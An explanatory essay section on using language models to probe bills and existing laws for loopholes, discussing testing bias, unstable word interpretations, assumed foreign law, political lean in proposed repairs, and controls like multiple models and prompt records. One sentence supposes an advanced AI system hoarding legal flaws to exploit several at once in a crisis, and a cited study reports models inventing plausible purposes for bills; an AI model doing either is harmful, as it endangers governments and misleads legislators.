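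Sadler and Sherburn call the problem with Australia's ban on dual citizens in parliament a legal zero-day, after software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows about them. By their definition, such a flaw takes effect as soon as someone notices it, without a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to fix. It wasn't a loophole, because nobody had found a way around the ban. The problem arose from foreign citizenship laws, which other parliaments can change without asking Australia, and from the family histories of individual members, not from an Australian bill.

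Even searching every old statute would miss some flaws, because some come from what people do rather than from the text. In 2013, for example, New Zealand discovered that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments.

A government could still search its existing laws, starting with those whose failure would stop it from working, such as the rules on elections, appointments and the power to tax. Publishing flaws in current law is riskier than publishing flaws in a bill, because people can exploit them immediately, without waiting for the law to take effect. Some flaws also take a long time to fix. For example, only a referendum can change Australia's constitution.

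For existing laws, it makes sense to tell officials about flaws before publishing them. Sadler and Sherburn worry that a hostile group, or an advanced AI system, could collect such flaws and use several at once during a crisis. A confidential search would let officials find some of them earlier, but they would have to guard the resulting list.

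## Bias in the tests and in the repairs

A test can treat people unequally even if every loophole it reports is real. If a team searches benefit rules closely and corporate tax rules lightly, most of its repairs will fall on benefit claimants. Bias can also enter through the meaning a model gives to an ordinary word, the interpretation a coder writes into a program, and the repair a model proposes.

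### Whom the team tests

Benefit rules are easier to test than the tax rules that wealthy people plan around. Programmers have already coded the rules for French housing and family benefits, and household surveys record many of the facts that decide a claim. Wealthy taxpayers' plans use trusts, foreign companies and the timing of income, and take experts hours to reconstruct. A team that starts with the rules that are easiest to test will mostly find loopholes that help benefit claimants, even if wealthy taxpayers' plans cost the government far more. It should therefore choose bills by the money at stake before considering which are easy to test, and publish the list.

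Letting a model choose which bills to test wouldn't remove the bias. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four distorted the real pattern of spending in the same way. The paper traces this to training data, where housing and youth unemployment get far more discussion than pensions and routine health care. A model that ranks bills for testing might also favor subjects that people write about a lot.

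### Ordinary words

Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, has twice asked chatbots what ordinary words in a legal text mean. One case was about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and the other was about the phrase "physically restrained". In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this method for weaknesses. They put Newsom's questions to Ministral-8B, a small open model, and then changed the wording slightly. They fixed the model's settings so that anyone could repeat the experiment.

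The model said the trampoline could be landscaping when asked whether it was, but when the researchers added "If not, what would you call it?", it said the work typically wasn't landscaping. It described physical force or confinement when asked for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", but added feeling held back emotionally when asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase.

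The researchers tested one model on two phrases and recorded a single answer to each prompt, so their experiment shows that such reversals happen but not how often. They call it a proof of concept. They also cite a test by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times. It gave a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer 32 times.

A larger study supports the finding, though two researchers worked on both. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked about each dispute in nine ways. The verdict changed with at least one of the wordings in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some wordings were confusing even for people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that a policy did not cover someone. GPT-4 was steadier than most and gave the same verdict on at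 least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes, about half. At its best, it predicted the majority view of human readers 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". All the models are old, and most are small. Neither team tested the models of late 2026, which may be steadier.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, looked for consistent bias as well as instability. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for the "reasonable" amount in 25 legal situations. Most model answers fell within the human range, but they varied much less than the human answers, and some differed from them in a consistent direction. The table gives the median answers.

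| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues see a tilt toward government and corporations in the models' answers. Part of it may come from memorized law, since US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removals and the prompt asked for a legal judgment. Across all the questions, the answers were also closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of everyone else. These differences were small but appeared in every family of models.

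In the example bill, which pays small companies $2,000 per hire, the word "company" could cause this kind of bias. If a model reads it as an incorporated business, the test never considers market traders, who would get nothing under that reading for taking on a first assistant. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. Drafters don't need that assumption because, unlike judges, they can still change the wording. They can ask several models to list possible readings and who would gain from each, then have the sponsors write a definition.

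### The wrong country's law

A model can also fill gaps in a prompt with the law of another country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 short questions on subjects such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 percent of the replies to English questions assumed American rules, and 53.3 percent of the replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. Users may not notice, since models in *Location Not Found* (2026) disclosed that they were using an American frame in only 1.4 percent of cases on average.

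An Irish or Australian team that asks in English whether an existing rule blocks a plan could get an answer based on American law. Naming the country and including its law in the prompt takes almost no effort.

Models also know less about some countries' politics. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for unusual local bills. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable political lean, although their method of comparing the models' reasons with the official ones is a poor way to detect a lean. If a model made up a bill's purpose in a loophole test, the team would judge every result against that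 made-up purpose.

### Choices fixed in code

The short program for the example bill contains an unintended bias. It counts each name on the list of hires only once, so a shop that hires two people named Maria Garcia receives $2,000 instead of $4,000. Shops lose the most in communities where many people share a few surnames. The sample cases would not reveal the error because none includes two people with the same name. Counting payroll numbers instead of names fixes it, but somebody has to notice the error before an agency starts processing claims with the program.

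Models can also turn a flexible standard into a fixed number. When Patel and colleagues asked models how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, most answered 24. If a coder let a model translate "reasonable notice", the program would probably require 24 hours, and a tenant with good reason to need longer could no longer argue for it.

### Political lean and proposed repairs

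Many researchers have found that language models give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. Those answers don't show how a model would repair a bill, and tests on real decisions give conflicting results.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions. The models agreed most with left-wing parties, but they were older models and most were small.

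*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested how newer models would vote on 48 Swiss referenda. Models that leaned left on a questionnaire mostly agreed with centrist parties on the referenda. Grok voted no on 45 and Mistral on 40, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the votes. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48, so some models may have remembered the results.

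Models' political leanings also vary by subject. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. On survey questions about welfare, health care and government spending, most models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. If these leanings carried over to repairs, a model's changes might be lenient toward benefit claimants and less predictable toward taxpayers. None of the three studies asked a model to draft anything, so a team has to measure this itself.

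Chen and colleagues showed models the same motion with and without the name of a party that had supposedly proposed it, and measured how much support changed. Support usually fell when the name belonged to a right-wing party. A drafting team could apply the same method by describing a loophole with and without naming the people who use it. Suppose a model proposes a penalty in 10 of 40 repairs when the prompt names nobody, and in 18 of 40 when it names benefit claimants. The difference of 20 percentage points comes from naming the group, because nothing else in the prompt has changed.

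### Two sisters with separate cafés

The ownership repair to the example bill counts companies as one if the same person owns more than half of each. A model attacking it would soon try relatives. Suppose an owner with 120 workers wants to hire 20 more and has a daughter form a company to hire them. The father runs both companies, and the daughter's collects $40,000, although the sponsors meant to exclude large employers. A team might add this repair:

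*Companies count as one company if members of the same family own more than half of each.*

Suppose two sisters own separate cafés with 30 workers each and share no money or staff. Each café has created three jobs this year, which would have earned it a $6,000 credit before the repair. The repaired law treats the cafés as one company with 60 workers, so neither sister gets anything. Two friends with identical cafés would keep their credits. The repair goes too far, and it does the most harm where many families own several small businesses.

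A better version would apply only if the same person also runs the companies.

| Case | Ownership repair only | Family repair | Family repair, same person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father runs the daughter's company | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each sister runs her own café | $6,000 each | Nothing | $6,000 each |
| The sisters' mother manages both cafés | $6,000 each | Nothing | Nothing |

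The last case is a policy question for the sponsors. The better version also costs more to enforce, because officials have to find out who runs each company.

### Searching for overreach

A search for plans that exploit loopholes counts money that goes to the wrong people but not money that fails to reach the right people. Each repair that causes more claims to be refused therefore looks like an improvement, and a text that paid nobody would get the best score.

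The correction is to count both the money wrongly paid and the money wrongly denied. Suppose ten large employers would wrongly collect $400,000 by using the daughter's company. Suppose also that 300 of the 6,000 small companies have owners whose relatives own other companies, and that counting all the family's companies together brings the headcount to 50 or more. The family repair would deny these 300 companies $6,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. A loophole search would count only the $400,000 saved, although the total error would have risen from $400,000 to $1.8 million.

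The model can search for overreach too if it is prompted to play an honest owner who has added jobs and had a claim refused, rather than an adviser selling plans. It then looks for the company that best fits the bill's purpose and receives the least. If the bill is written in code, a solver can look for a separately run company with fewer than 50 workers that adds a job and gets nothing. Rechecking a few known honest companies after each repair is useful, but it would catch the sisters' case only if somebody had already thought of it.

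Each exception that this search suggests may open another loophole. For instance, the father could put the daughter in charge on paper, so the team has to run both searches on the same text after every repair.

### Controls and their costs

| Control | What it can catch | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | One model's peculiarities | More answers to read | Models share some leans |
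| Both searches | Repairs that grow stricter each round | Twice the work | Misses companies nobody describes |
| Changes in wording and affected group | Answers that depend on phrasing or on who benefits | Multiplies the attempts | Covers only the groups the team names |
| Records of every prompt | Picking the prompt that gives a convenient answer | Little time, but secure storage | Doesn't detect a lean by itself |
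| A named person who decides | Choices that nobody takes responsibility for | Senior staff time | That person has views too |

Testing one clause with three models, two searches, three wordings and three groups takes 54 attempts. These cost little to run, but reading the answers at 15 minutes each takes 13.5 hours. A program can sort the answers so that a lawyer reads mainly the cases where they differ. That saves time but hides any bias that all the models share. Barmettler found that the models' questionnaire answers were more alike than those of politicians within a single party, so agreement among models is weak evidence of neutrality. People from the affected groups, such as small family employers, should read a sample of the results.

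Waldon and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which users keep rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want. The record should therefore include the model version, the settings and the prompts whose answers the team rejected. The researchers recommend open models, because companies can change the hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot without notice. But a team may find fewer loopholes with an open model, so it could search for them with the strongest commercial model and repeat the disputed questions on an open one.

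The named person should decide between competing readings and repairs and write down why. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) proposes a similar role for judges, who would have to weigh a model's reading of a contract as evidence that each side can challenge.

### Human drafting is biased too

Defenders of these tools can reply that drafting without them isn't neutral either. Lobbyists offer legislators free research and drafting to help their clients. Sanders and Schneier argue that the risks of AI-written law are real but "not dramatically different from what we endure today". Honest drafters also have blind spots. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated how many others shared their reading of a legal text.

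The reply is a good argument against rejecting the tools for being imperfect, but a weaker one for trusting them. Lucau and Voicu note that a politician can judge a human adviser by track record and affiliations, but can't inspect a model's training. Lobbyists for rival interests also push in different directions, whereas many legislatures may use the same few models and get the same bias in all their laws.

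One advantage of models over lobbyists is that a team can ask a model the same question dozens of times and change only the group it affects. The team can still put a lobbyist's clause through both searches to see which companies gain and which lose.
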